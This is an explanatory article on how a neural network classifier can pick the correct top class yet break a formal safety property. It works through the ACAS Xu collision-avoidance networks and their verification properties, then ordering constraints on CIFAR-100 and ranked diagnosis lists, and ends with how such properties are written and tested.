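# Accuracy and safety in classifiers: how a network can be right about an input and still break a safety property there

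## Two ways to judge a classifier's answer

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. It might sort photographs by the animal in them, or radar readings by the manoeuvre an aircraft should fly. Many classifiers are neural networks, which are mathematical functions whose parameters come from training on examples. Such a network outputs a score for each class (the technical literature often calls these scores logits). The class with the highest score, called the top class, is the network's prediction.

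A network *f* takes an input *x* and returns *f*(*x*), a list of *m* scores, one for each class. The prediction is the class with the largest score. The scores also rank the other classes, but the prediction omits that ranking.

The familiar way to judge a network is to ask whether its prediction is correct. *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (Leino, Fromherz and colleagues, 2021) defines accuracy at a single input using an oracle, an idealised classifier that gives the correct class for every input. A network is accurate at an input when its top class matches the oracle's. In practice, developers use a test set of labelled examples in place of the oracle, and the accuracy they publish is the share of those examples on which the top class matches the label. The oracle definition is easier to reason about because it does not depend on which inputs are in the test set.

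The other way is to check the output against a safety property, a rule written in advance of the form "if the input meets this precondition, the output must meet this postcondition". An input violates the property when it meets the precondition but the network's output breaks the postcondition. If the input doesn't meet the precondition, the property holds whatever the output. A network is safe at an input when its output there violates none of the stated properties. This is a narrow sense of "safe", because the list of properties may be incomplete.

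Accuracy depends only on the top class, but a property's postcondition can concern the whole output. It may restrict which class comes last, or whether one class outranks another. Leino and colleagues call a property a safe-ordering constraint if its postcondition concerns only the order of the scores, not their values.

The distinction is older than this terminology. *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models* (2019), a paper on language tasks, calls a prediction incorrect if it disagrees with what is known to be true, and calls predictions inconsistent if they break a known rule.

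Checking a safety property also takes different information from checking accuracy. Judging whether a network is accurate at an input requires the right answer for that input. Checking a property requires only the input, the output and the rule, so it can be done on unlabelled inputs. The two standards usually differ in strictness as well. *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (2025) expresses both as rates, using "prediction accuracy" for the share of correct predictions and "constraint accuracy" for the share of random samples that satisfy a constraint. But while 99% accuracy is good by most standards, a safety guarantee normally covers every input that meets the precondition, so a single violation defeats it.

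### ACAS Xu and its 45 networks

Most of the research on this subject uses one example from aviation. The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X, or ACAS X, is a family of systems that warn an aircraft about nearby traffic and advise it how to avoid a collision. ACAS Xu is the variant for unmanned aircraft. The literature calls the aircraft that carries the system the ownship and the other aircraft the intruder. For horizontal avoidance ACAS Xu issues one of five advisories, which also serve as the five classes of the classifier:

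- class 0, clear of conflict (no change of course needed)
- class 1, weak left
- class 2, weak right
- class 3, strong left
- class 4, strong right

A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn by 3.0.

Seven quantities describe an encounter. Five give its geometry in the horizontal plane: the distance to the intruder, the angle to the intruder, the intruder's heading relative to the ownship, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The sixth is the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. The seventh is the previous advisory, which the system uses to avoid switching back and forth between advisories.

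Instead of writing rules for turning these quantities into advice, the designers posed collision avoidance as an optimisation problem, solved it offline, and stored the results in a table with a score for every advisory in every situation. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) puts the table at 120 million situations. With five scores for each, it holds 600 million numbers and takes up more than 2 GB, even after the designers had thinned the original table by a factor of 180. Certified aircraft computers are often old, because certifying new ones is slow and expensive, and Julian and colleagues estimated that a representation would need to be under about 120 MB to suit them. Memory has grown since then, but not by enough. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) cites 512 MB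 for the latest variants of one flight management computer, while embedding the table-driven system needs at least 4 GiB.

Julian and colleagues therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the table approximately. Later researchers adopted a version with 45 networks, which *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes in detail. Each network covers one combination of the five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time to loss of vertical separation (0, 1, 5, 10, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 seconds). Since these two of the seven quantities are fixed for each network, it takes the other five as inputs. It has six hidden layers with 300 units in total, and five outputs, one score per advisory. All 45 networks together need less than 3 MB.

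The table is the natural standard for these networks, so accuracy here means choosing the advisory the table ranks first. This is a convention, and the table is not infallible. Julian and colleagues found that their network did better than the table on most of their measures in simulated encounters, apparently because a continuous function smooths over artefacts of the table's grid. Agreement with the table also depends heavily on which advisory the table gives. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, compared five of the 45 networks with lookup tables point by point. The networks matched the table on 92% to 99% of points where its advisory was clear of conflict, but on only 57% to 70% of points where it called for a turn. The networks stem from an early prototype, so part of that gap may reflect a different version of the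 table. Even so, a single average over all points would mostly reflect situations in which the aircraft doesn't need to do anything.

Accuracy on a finite set of points was not enough for certification anyway. Katz and colleagues note that earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, and that no number of simulations can rule out faulty behaviour at inputs that were not simulated. They wrote ten properties for the networks and built a program, Reluplex, to prove such properties or find violations. The networks are tiny by current standards and the properties are nearly a decade old, but both remain in use. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the ACAS Xu benchmark was still part of this annual contest for verification programs.

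### Which end of the scale is best

Papers differ on whether the lowest or the highest score marks the best advisory, which causes confusion. In the networks that Katz and colleagues tested, the lowest score is best. The scores behave like costs, and Boniol and colleagues likewise describe the table as storing expected costs, from which the system picks the smallest. Julian and colleagues, like Christensen and colleagues, write the best action as the one with the highest score. Leino and colleagues convert the scores so that the highest is best, because that is the usual convention for classifiers.

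From here on, the highest score is always the best. We multiply each score from the original networks by −1 and restate their properties to match, so "lowest" becomes "highest", and an upper limit of 1,500 on a score becomes a lower limit of −1,500.

Readers who consult the sources should check the scoring convention in each one, since a mistake can turn a property into something close to its opposite. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) states the second of the ten properties as requiring that clear of conflict not be the optimal action, and treats an output as unsafe when the first score is the minimum. The appendix by Katz and colleagues requires that clear of conflict not have the *maximal* score, which means it must not be the worst action, because lower scores are better. An output that ranks clear of conflict as the best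 action therefore satisfies the original property but violates the restated one.

### A correct answer that breaks a property

Property 2, in the converted form, requires that clear of conflict not have the lowest score when the intruder is distant and much slower than the ownship. Katz and colleagues define these conditions as an intruder at least 55,947.691 feet (about 17 kilometres) away and flying at 60 feet per second or less, with the ownship flying at 1,145 feet per second or more. The property applies to the 36 networks whose previous advisory was not clear of conflict, and most of them break it.

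The rule is based on the idea that when a slow intruder is that far off, carrying on as before may not be the best advice, but it should hardly be the worst of the five options.

Leino and colleagues use this property to show that a network can be accurate and unsafe at the same input. Take an input that meets the precondition and suppose that the oracle's class there is 1, weak left. (A turn may look odd with the intruder 17 kilometres away. Katz and colleagues report, however, that the networks lean strongly towards repeating the previous advisory, so an aircraft already in a turn can get the same advice again.) Now suppose that the network's output is

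[100, 900, 300, 140, 500].

The highest score, 900, belongs to class 1, the oracle's class, so the network is accurate at this input. The lowest score, 100, belongs to class 0, clear of conflict. Property 2 forbids this, so the network is also unsafe at this input. The scores are hypothetical, but one example is enough for Leino and colleagues to show that a network can be both accurate and unsafe at the same input.

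Rearranging the same five numbers gives the other three combinations. In every row below, the input meets the precondition of property 2 and the oracle's class is 1.

| Scores for classes 0 to 4 | Top class | Lowest class | Accurate | Safe under property 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [140, 900, 300, 100, 500] | 1, weak left | 3, strong left | yes | yes |
| [100, 900, 300, 140, 500] | 1, weak left | 0, clear of conflict | yes | no |
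| [140, 500, 300, 100, 900] | 4, strong right | 3, strong left | no | yes |
| [100, 500, 300, 140, 900] | 4, strong right | 0, clear of conflict | no | no |

The rows of the table differ only by two swaps of scores. Swapping 900 and 500 between classes 1 and 4 changes whether the network is accurate, without affecting the bottom of the ranking. Whether the network is safe depends on the other swap, of 100 and 140 between classes 0 and 3, which doesn't affect the top. A test of accuracy gives the same result for the first two rows, however many labelled examples it uses, because they differ only in scores that the test doesn't use. The aircraft's software does use them, since it combines scores across several possible positions of the intruder before choosing an advisory.

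Many other scores would give the same result. Five different scores can be ordered in 120 ways. With the oracle's class fixed at 1, 24 of these orders are accurate, and 6 of those 24 put clear of conflict last, so a quarter of the accurate orders break property 2. The share is a little lower among the inaccurate orders, 18 of 96, because some of them put clear of conflict first, where it cannot also be last. Being right about the top class therefore gives no protection here. These counts do not estimate a failure rate, because a trained network will not produce all orders equally often.

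An output can be accurate but unsafe under property 2 only where the correct advice is a turn. If the oracle's class were 0, an accurate network would put clear of conflict first and so satisfy the property automatically. The input must also meet the property's precondition. The same five scores would not violate property 2 if the intruder were two kilometres away, because the property does not apply at that distance.

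### A safe answer that is still wrong

The third row of the table already contains a safe mistake, but Property 3 shows more clearly why to expect such mistakes. It requires that clear of conflict not be the top class when an intruder is straight ahead and closing. The intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of dead ahead, and flying almost exactly towards the ownship. The two speeds are at least 980 and 960 feet per second, so the aircraft would cover the remaining horizontal distance in under a second. The property applies to 42 of the networks. The three exceptions are the networks for a previous advisory of clear of conflict and at least 60 seconds of vertical separation left.

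Property 3 rules out one of the five answers but doesn't specify which way to turn or how hard. Suppose the oracle's class at such an input is 4, strong right, and the network's output is again [100, 900, 300, 140, 500], which makes weak left its top class. The network satisfies property 3 because clear of conflict is not the top class, but it advises a gentle turn in the wrong direction. Leino and colleagues describe many expert specifications as underconstrained in this sense, because they rule out some behavior without specifying what the classifier should do. The network has to learn from the training data which of the four turns to choose, and the only way to check whether it did is to compare its answers with the correct ones.

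A network can be proven to satisfy properties 2 and 3 at every input and still be useless. An extreme example is a network that ignores its input and always returns [500, 900, 300, 140, 100], so that it always advises weak left. Clear of conflict is never last, so property 2 holds, and it is never first, so property 3 holds too.

Some properties do require one particular answer. Katz and colleagues' property 5 requires "strong right" when the intruder is near and approaching from the left, and their property 6 requires "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away. A network that satisfies such a property is also accurate in the region the property covers, provided that the oracle satisfies it too. That region can be small, and each of these two properties applies to only one of the 45 networks.

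If the oracle obeys the properties, every violation of property 3 is also a wrong answer, which is not true of property 2. A network that violates property 3 makes clear of conflict the top class at an input where the oracle's class is one of the turns, so a labelled example at that input would expose the violation. An output can therefore be accurate but unsafe only under a property that restricts more than the choice of top class. Property 2 restricts the ranking below first place. Property 1, which has the same precondition as property 2, requires clear of conflict to score at least −1,500, and a network can break that limit even when the correct class is on top.

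## Does anything below the top class matter?

Whether the classes below the top one matter depends on the classifier's downstream consumer, the software or person that uses its output to make a decision. If the consumer uses only the top class, the order of the others cannot affect any decision, so an accurate output that breaks a rule about the lower ranks does no harm. If the consumer uses more of the output, a wrong order among the lower classes can lead to a wrong decision even when the top class is correct.

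Collision avoidance systems include both kinds of consumer. In *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), Sydney Katz (not Guy Katz of Reluplex), Moss and colleagues describe how the older Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) handles several intruders at once. TCAS first picks the best advisory for each intruder separately, then merges the picks by fixed rules, with no scores for the rejected advisories. For instance, if several picks are in the same direction, it issues the strongest of them.

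Boniol and colleagues went further by deliberately discarding the scores and keeping only the top advisory for each situation. They converted the ACAS Xu tables into binary decision diagrams, which are graphs of yes/no tests that end in an answer. This shrank each table from 944 MB to less than 3 MB without changing any top advisory. They acknowledge that the diagrams cannot directly handle encounters with several intruders, because ACAS Xu needs the scores for those. Adding the scores back would take about 15 more bits and make the diagrams much larger.

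Boniol and colleagues say that their diagrams work correctly for a single intruder. That holds if the system knows the intruder's exact position, which it does not in flight.

### Weighting the scores over several possible states

Aircraft sensors are imperfect, so ACAS Xu works with several possible states of the encounter at once. Julian and colleagues explain that a filter turns the noisy measurements into a set of sample states, each with a weight for how plausible it is. The system then chooses

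the advisory *a* that maximises Σᵢ *b*(*s*ᵢ) · *Q*(*s*ᵢ, *a*),

where *s*ᵢ is the *i*th sample state, *b*(*s*ᵢ) is its weight, and *Q*(*s*ᵢ, *a*) is the score of advisory *a* in that state. In words, the system multiplies each advisory's score in each state by the weight of the state, adds up the results, and picks the advisory with the highest total. Every score enters the sum, including the lowest. Julian and colleagues give this formula as their reason for making the networks learn the score values as well as the best advisory, for which they designed a special loss function.

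A small example with invented numbers shows how this can go wrong. Suppose there are three advisories (clear, left and right) and two possible states, A with weight 0.6 and B with weight 0.4.

| | Clear | Left | Right | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True scores in state A | 8 | 10 | 0 | left |
| True scores in state B | 8 | 0 | 10 | right |
| **Weighted total of true scores** | 8 | 6 | 4 | clear |
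| Network's scores in state A | −1 | 10 | 0 | left |
| Network's scores in state B | −1 | 0 | 10 | right |
| **Weighted total of network's scores** | −1 | 6 | 4 | left |

With the true scores, "clear" wins even though it isn't the best advisory in either state, because it is a close second in both, while each turn is good in one state and terrible in the other. The network has the right top class in both states, but it ranks "clear" last, so the aircraft turns left, which is the worst of the three options if B is the real state.

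A consumer that received only the top two classes would have made the same mistake, since "left" has 0.6 of the weight and "right" has 0.4. Only scores below the top support "clear".

A wrong order below the top class can change the outcome only when the top class differs between sample states. If one advisory has the highest score in every sample state, it also has the highest weighted total, because its score is higher than each rival's in every term of the sum. Boniol and colleagues describe the advisories as forming contiguous regions, so well inside a region the samples should usually have the same top class. The top class will tend to differ between samples near the borders, where Boniol and colleagues also locate most of the networks' errors. A count of violations can therefore overstate the danger for this consumer, since many violations may lie where the top class is the same in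 every sample state.

### Several intruders, and advisories the system rules out

ACAS X also compares scores across intruders. According to Katz, Moss and colleagues, it computes the scores for each intruder as if that intruder were alone. For each advisory it then takes the lowest of these scores, and it issues the advisory whose lowest score is highest. In one of their illustrations, two intruders are equally far away on opposite sides of the ownship. A turn in either direction could be equally bad, so the system selects no manoeuvre. Julian and colleagues mention adding the scores across intruders as an alternative.

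The numbers in the table above also apply here if A and B stand for two intruders instead of two possible states. With the true scores, the lowest values for clear, left and right across the two intruders are 8, 0 and 0, so "clear" ranks first. With the network's scores, they are −1, 0 and 0, so the two turns tie for first, though each is the worst option for one of the intruders. Adding the scores instead gives 16, 10 and 10 with the true scores and −2, 10 and 10 with the network's, so the network's error has the same effect under either rule.

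Encounters with more than one intruder are rare, but a certified system must handle them. Julian and colleagues designed for up to 30 intruders at a time. As with uncertain states, the lower ranks matter only if the intruders require different advisories, which becomes more likely with more intruders.

The lower ranks can matter even with a single intruder in a known position. When both aircraft carry a collision avoidance system, one selects its manoeuvre first and sends the other a message such as "Do Not Turn Left". ACAS X then applies a large penalty to the scores of the forbidden advisories. If the top class is among them, the aircraft follows the highest-ranked advisory that is still allowed, which may be the one the network ranked second or third.

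Another of these penalties, which are called online costs, lowers the scores of "clear of conflict" and the weak turns after a strong turn, so that the system doesn't end a strong alert too early. When Julian and colleagues simulated their networks, the aircraft reversed the direction of their turns more often than expected, even though the networks' advisories closely matched the table's before online costs were applied. The training method had widened the gap between the best score and the second-best, so the penalties changed the networks' choices less often than the table's. Over 10 million simulated encounters, the probability of a reversal was 4.4% with these networks and 2.7% with the table. It fell to 3.1% when Julian and colleagues retrained the networks to account for the online costs.

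This is better evidence than any invented example that a good match on the top class is not enough for this consumer. However, the fault was in the size of the gaps between scores. A network can order the classes perfectly and still get those gaps wrong, so a safe-ordering constraint would not have caught it.

In the later versions of their networks, Julian and colleagues left one penalty on "clear of conflict" out of the training data and applied it online instead, by subtracting it from the network's output. The system then acts on the ranking of the adjusted scores, so a proof about the network's raw output would need further argument to cover that ranking.

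### Ranked lists of diagnoses

Some physicians also use ranked output. A differential diagnosis is a list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms, and some AI systems produce such lists in order of likelihood. *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians* describes a randomised trial in which physicians had two minutes for each of 16 written cases. One group read only the case, while the other also saw the AI's ten most likely diagnoses. Everyone could write down up to three diagnoses, from most to least likely.

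*Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, an analysis of data from a randomised trial, found that physicians who saw the AI's list gave significantly more diagnoses identical to those on it. They filled about as many answer spaces as the group without the list (490 of 528 versus 485 of 528), so the list appears to have changed which diagnoses they considered likely enough to write down. Attending physicians, and physicians who did not trust AI, were more reluctant to accept its suggestions.

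For a human reader, a condition's exact rank may matter less than whether it appears at all. *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially* reports a randomised experiment on checklists of possible diagnoses, with no AI involved. When the checklist included the correct diagnosis, 89% of the participants' own lists did too. When the checklist omitted it, only 66% did, about the same as the 69% for participants who were just prompted to think of alternatives. If an AI system's list affects readers similarly, leaving a dangerous condition out of the top ten could do harm that moving it from fourth place to sixth would not.

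Other consumers of a classifier's output use only the ranks. *Effects of Combinational Use of Additional Differential Diagnostic Generators* tested ways of merging the lists from two or three diagnostic programs. One method weights each diagnosis by 1/*n*, where *n* is its place on a list, and adds up the weights across the lists. A diagnosis ranked second on three lists scores 1.5, while one ranked first on a single list and absent from the other two scores 1. As with "clear" in the two-state example, an option that is never ranked first can win overall.

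### An image classifier that broke its requirement on 98% of inputs

Leino and colleagues wrote an ordering requirement for a very different kind of classifier, which labels images from CIFAR-100. This standard dataset has 60,000 small colour images in 100 classes, which fall into 20 groups of five. "Whale", for example, is in a group with dolphin, seal, otter and beaver. The requirement is that all five classes in the predicted class's group score higher than the other 95. Formally, if the top class is in group *C*, then *y*ᵢ > *y*ⱼ for every class *i* in *C* and every class *j* outside it, where *y* is the list of scores. The requirement applies to the predicted group even when the prediction is wrong, so a network that mistakes a whale for a lion can still satisfy it by ranking the other large carnivores next.

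The requirement is meant to protect a consumer modelled on ACAS Xu. This consumer runs the classifier on several samples because its sensor is imperfect. It averages the scores of the classes that appear in the top five places and chooses the class with the highest average. Leino and colleagues consider it reasonable to demand that the chosen class share a group with the top class of at least one sample. Their requirement guarantees this because, when it holds, the top five classes for each sample all belong to the same group, and the consumer chooses only from these classes.

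Leino and colleagues worked with two networks trained on CIFAR-100, a small one with about 1 million parameters and ResNet-50, a standard one with about 24 million. They report that "the original network" violated the requirement on about 98% of its inputs, but don't say which of the two they mean.

Ordinary training does not directly train a network to satisfy this requirement. The usual training loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, depends on the score of the correct class and the combined size of all the others, so swapping the scores of two incorrect classes doesn't change it. For a picture of a whale, the loss is no higher when the network ranks "shark" above "beaver", although the requirement forbids that ranking. A whale looks more like a shark than like a beaver, so an output that breaks the requirement may describe the picture more sensibly.

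A network is also very unlikely to meet the requirement by chance. If the 99 classes below the top were in random order, the right four would take the next four places about once in 3.8 million inputs. The network met the requirement on about 2% of inputs, tens of thousands of times as often. It had evidently learnt a good deal about which classes belong together, even though ordinary training doesn't specify the groups.

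A single class from the wrong group in fifth place is enough to break the requirement, even if its average is far below the highest, so the 98% figure does not measure how often the consumer would choose wrongly. With only one sample, the consumer would choose the top class, and what it needs would hold regardless of how the other classes were ordered. Leino and colleagues do not report how often the consumer, which is hypothetical, would have chosen a class from the wrong group. That rate would be more useful than the 98% for judging the harm.

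The result does show that training for accuracy can leave an ordering requirement almost entirely unmet. If a real application depended on this requirement, its developers would have to train the network to meet it or enforce it afterwards.

### Do uncalibrated scores mean anything?

A sceptic could object that the scores mean too little to support rules about the lower ranks. A score is calibrated when its value corresponds to something measurable. For instance, about 80% of the predictions to which a calibrated classifier assigns a probability of 80% should be correct. A neural network's raw scores are typically not calibrated. Leino and colleagues agree, and point out that one can rescale a network's scores without affecting its behaviour as a classifier.

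They reply that the order may carry meaning even if the exact values do not. They treat the order as conveying the network's "belief" about which classes are more likely, so they leave out property 1, which limits a value. The order is more robust than the values, since it doesn't change under any rescaling that keeps larger scores larger, but it could still be arbitrary. The network scored far above chance in the CIFAR-100 result, which suggests that the lower ranks contain real information. The result is only weak support for trusting those ranks in detail, because cross-entropy does not reward a network for getting them right.

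How well the reply works also depends on the consumer. It works for the program that merges lists of diagnoses by rank, because that program doesn't use the scores. It works less well for ACAS Xu, which adds up scores across states. In the two-state example, doubling all the network's scores in state B only preserves the order within each state, but the weighted totals become −1.4, 6 and 8, and the aircraft turns right instead of left. Rescaling is harmless to ACAS Xu only if it applies equally to every state in the sum.

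The objection is weaker, however, against ACAS Xu than against an image classifier, because the ACAS Xu networks imitate a table that gives a correct value for every score. The single large network that Julian and colleagues trained first had a typical (root mean square) error of 0.923, while the table's values have a standard deviation of about 17.9. For a consumer like this one, a rule about order only partly checks the accuracy of the scores, which developers can also measure directly. The rule would flag the network in the two-state example for ranking "clear" last, but correcting the order alone would not restore the right decision.

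## Writing the safety property and testing it against the labels

A program can't check the rule "Clear of conflict should not be the worst advice when a slow intruder is far away" until someone defines "slow", "far away", and what "worst" means for a list of five numbers. Leino and colleagues define a small formal language for such rules, in which a safe-ordering constraint is a pair ⟨*P*, *Q*⟩ of a precondition *P* and a postcondition *Q*.

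*P* can be any decidable statement about the input, meaning that a program can always work out whether it is true. But *Q* can only be built from comparisons of two scores, *y*ᵢ < *y*ⱼ, combined using "and" and "or".

Property 2 looks like this:

*P*: *ρ* ≥ 55,947.691 and *v*own ≥ 1,145 and *v*int ≤ 60

*Q*: *y*₁ < *y*₀ or *y*₂ < *y*₀ or *y*₃ < *y*₀ or *y*₄ < *y*₀

Here *ρ* is the distance to the intruder in feet, and *v*own and *v*int are the speeds of the ownship and the intruder in feet per second. *Q* is true if any other advisory scores lower than clear of conflict, so it is false only when clear of conflict has the lowest score. For the output [100, 900, 300, 140, 500], all four comparisons fail because no score is below 100. *P* omits the condition on the previous advisory because that advisory determines which of the 45 networks runs and is not an input to any of them.

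The language has no "not" and doesn't need one, because Leino and colleagues assume that two scores are never equal (ties can be broken arbitrarily), so the opposite of *y*ᵢ < *y*ⱼ is *y*ⱼ < *y*ᵢ. Reversing the four comparisons in property 2 gives the postcondition of property 3, that clear of conflict is not the top class. Requiring a particular class on top takes "and" instead of "or". Property 5, for example, requires strong right, which is written *y*₀ < *y*₄ and *y*₁ < *y*₄ and *y*₂ < *y*₄ and *y*₃ < *y*₄.

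The CIFAR-100 requirement fits too. Its precondition is true of every image, and its postcondition is that all five classes in at least one of the 20 groups outscore the other 95. Written out, the postcondition has 20 alternatives of 475 comparisons each.

Nine of the ten ACAS Xu properties fit this language. Property 1 does not, because it compares the score for "clear of conflict" with the fixed number −1,500 instead of with another score. Rescaling the scores can therefore change whether it holds. If a network gives "clear of conflict" a score of −200, multiplying all its scores by ten preserves every ranking but breaks property 1.

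Other formats do allow fixed numbers. *SpecRepair* (Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues, 2021) accepts any condition of the form *g*(*y*) ≥ 0, where *g* is a computable function of the scores. Property 1 is then *y*₀ + 1,500 ≥ 0. The same format can require a minimum gap between two scores, which would be useful for ACAS Xu, where gaps of the wrong size made simulated aircraft reverse their turns too often. But a precondition can give each input variable only one interval, so property 6, which covers intruders more than about 40 degrees to either side of dead ahead, has to be split in two.

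### Preconditions on sensor readings and on images

The ACAS Xu preconditions are easy to write because every input to the networks is a physical quantity with a unit. An expert can set the threshold for a "slow" intruder at 60 feet per second. A CIFAR-100 image, by contrast, consists of 3,072 numbers, each giving the brightness of one colour in one pixel, and no simple set of ranges for these numbers corresponds to "the picture contains a whale". Any program that could decide this would be an image classifier. The definition permits using a second classifier as the precondition, but the guarantee would then cover the images that this classifier recognises as whales, which may not be all the images of whales.

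One way around this is to write a property that, like the CIFAR-100 requirement, does not refer to the image's content. Another is to start from a particular image, as Bauer-Marquart and colleagues do. Each of their image properties requires the correct class to keep the highest score when each pixel varies by up to a small amount *ε*. A hundred such properties cover only the inputs near a hundred images.

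Marzari, Mastroeni and Farinelli (2025), in *Advancing Neural Network Verification Through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation*, took a similar approach with a simulated robot that has to follow a person without bumping into them. They describe one dangerous situation as the person walking towards the robot, but they checked a situation from a recorded run, with disturbances such as a patch of bright light added to the camera image. A proof for that situation doesn't cover every way a person might approach.

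Even for sensor readings, the expert's numbers usually differ from the network's, because developers tend to normalise inputs (rescale them to similar ranges). Someone therefore has to convert "60 feet per second" before a verifier can use it. Vehicle, a specification language for neural networks, lets users write properties in the original units and handles the conversion itself. *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) uses Vehicle for a network that chooses doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if its concentration in the blood gets too high. The property uses clinical units, and Vehicle reads the normalisation figures from a file. Vehicle also accepts constants for an individual patient, so the same specification works for different patients.

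Sirman and colleagues also had to find a property of the network that was worth proving. The patient needs the drug concentration to stay below a toxic limit throughout the treatment, but this depends on how the body clears the drug over many doses, which a verifier for neural networks can't represent. They therefore looked for a sufficient condition on a single dose, which is that the current concentration plus the peak the new dose would add must not exceed the limit. A verifier can check this condition because it is linear in the dose. They then used Rocq, a program for checking mathematical proofs, to prove that in their simplified model of the body, the concentration never exceeds the limit if every dose meets the condition. Vehicle translates a single specification for both the verifier and Rocq, which removes the risk that the property the verifier checks differs from the one the proof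 relies on.

Vehicle is still bound by the verifier's limits. The properties it sends must be linear, so Sirman and colleagues had to replace two exponential terms with upper and lower approximations that they calculated separately.

### Testing a draft property

A safety property can be easy to state and still be wrong, so a draft is worth testing before running a verifier for hours or retraining a network to satisfy it.

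The simplest test is whether any input meets the precondition. If none does, every network satisfies the property, and a proof of it is worthless. A typing error can cause this. *UR4NNV* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) lists the ten ACAS Xu properties in a table that requires the distance for property 6 to be at least 12,000 feet and at most 6,000, which is impossible. The upper limit in the original is 62,000. The table also requires strong right for property 9, although both the original and the paper's own description in words require strong left. Trying each property on a few inputs and outputs with known verdicts would catch both mistakes.

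A set of properties should also be possible to satisfy at every input. Leino and colleagues give a small example with one input number *x* and two classes:

- if *x* ≤ 0.5, then *y*₀ < *y*₁
- if *x* ≥ 0.5, then *y*₁ < *y*₀

Each rule can be satisfied by itself, but both apply at *x* = 0.5, where no output satisfies both. Every network therefore violates one of the rules at that point, and no amount of training would produce one that passes. Changing "≥" to ">" in the second rule removes the conflict.

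Comparing the properties in pairs can miss some of these clashes. For example, any two of the postconditions *y*₀ < *y*₁, *y*₁ < *y*₂ and *y*₂ < *y*₀ are compatible, but all three together would put class 0 below itself. Leino and colleagues detect this by drawing an arrow from the higher class to the lower one for every comparison. If the arrows form no loop, some ranking satisfies all the comparisons. Where the postconditions contain "or", there must be a compatible choice of one alternative from each, and the number of combinations can grow quickly. Two properties with four alternatives each give 16 combinations, while ten such properties give about a million.

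The ACAS Xu properties pass this test. Under the input ranges that Katz and colleagues list, no two of the nine ordering properties apply to the same network at the same input. Properties 2 and 10 come close to overlapping, since both cover distant intruders for one of the networks, but property 10 requires an intruder speed of at least 600 feet per second and property 2 requires at most 60. Property 1 overlaps with properties 2, 6 and 7, but an output that ranks clear of conflict first with a score of 0 satisfies all four.

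### Testing a property against the correct answers

The properties should also be compatible with the correct answers. At every input, some output should satisfy all the properties that apply and rank the oracle's class first. If no output does both at some input, any network must be inaccurate or unsafe there. Leino and colleagues rely on this assumption to prove that their run-time correction preserves accuracy.

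Developers can run this test on labelled examples. For each example, they add the comparisons that rank the label first, then look for loops as before. If the test fails, either the label is wrong or the property is, perhaps because its precondition covers situations its author didn't think of.

Property 3 may illustrate this. Property 4 also forbids the advisory "clear of conflict", but for an intruder straight ahead that the ownship is overtaking. Katz and colleagues exempted three networks from both properties. Liang and colleagues checked those three networks and found that all of them break both.

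The networks might well be right to answer "clear of conflict". They run only when the aircraft have at least 60 seconds left before they lose vertical separation. The aircraft pass each other within a second under property 3 and within about nine seconds under property 4, long before they could be at the same height. If the oracle also answers "clear of conflict", the properties are wrong for these networks, which could explain the exemption.

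The test can't detect a bad rule about the lower ranks. Property 2 always passes, because whichever class is correct, some ranking puts that class first and keeps clear of conflict out of last place. Checking whether property 2 is a sensible rule therefore requires a reference that ranks all the classes, which labels don't do. The ACAS Xu table does rank them all, so its designers could look up whether it ever ranks clear of conflict last in the region that property 2 covers.

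Outside researchers are in a weaker position because the data used to train the 45 networks isn't public. Leino and colleagues measured accuracy on 5,000 synthetic points per network, labeled by the original networks. These labels are of little use for testing a property. If a network wrongly outputs "clear of conflict" where property 3 forbids it, the label is wrong too, so the test would show a conflict between the property and the label when the error is in the network.

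### When an accurate output has to comply

An accurate output has the same top class as the oracle, so if the oracle satisfies property 3, the output does too. The same holds for any property whose postcondition depends only on the top class, provided the oracle's class satisfies that postcondition wherever the property applies.

An accurate output can therefore break a property only if one of these two conditions fails, which can happen in four ways:

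- The property concerns the ranks below the top, like property 2.
- The property concerns the sizes of the scores, like property 1.
- The property compares the output with the network's outputs at other inputs, usually nearby ones.
- The property contradicts the oracle, as property 3 may do for the three exempt networks.

If a violated property contradicts the oracle, the author of the property should correct it, because a network can satisfy it only by giving wrong answers. If the property concerns the lower ranks or the sizes of the scores, a network may be able to satisfy it without changing any predictions.

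The table below classifies the ten ACAS Xu properties by Katz and colleagues' definitions, with the highest score treated as the best. The last column assumes that the oracle obeys the property.

| Property | Requirement | Networks | Classes allowed on top | Can an accurate output break it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clear of conflict scores at least −1,500 | 45 | any | yes (score size) |
| 2 | Clear of conflict is not last | 36 | any | yes (lower ranks) |
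| 3 | Clear of conflict is not on top | 42 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | no |
| 4 | Clear of conflict is not on top | 42 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | no |
| 5 | Strong right is on top | 1 | 4 | no |
| 6 | Clear of conflict is on top | 1 | 0 | no |
| 7 | Neither strong turn is on top | 1 | 0, 1, 2 | no |
| 8 | Clear of conflict or weak left is on top | 1 | 0, 1 | no |
| 9 | Strong left is on top | 1 | 3 | no |
| 10 | Clear of conflict is on top | 1 | 0 | no |

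Property 2 is the only one of the ten that restricts the ranking below the top class. The nine ordering properties give 126 combinations of a property and a network, and 36 of these involve property 2. In the other 90, any violation is also a wrong answer if the oracle obeys the property. Most of this benchmark therefore tests the choice of top class, and one could not tell from a total such as "120 of 126 combinations are safe" whether any accurate output was unsafe.

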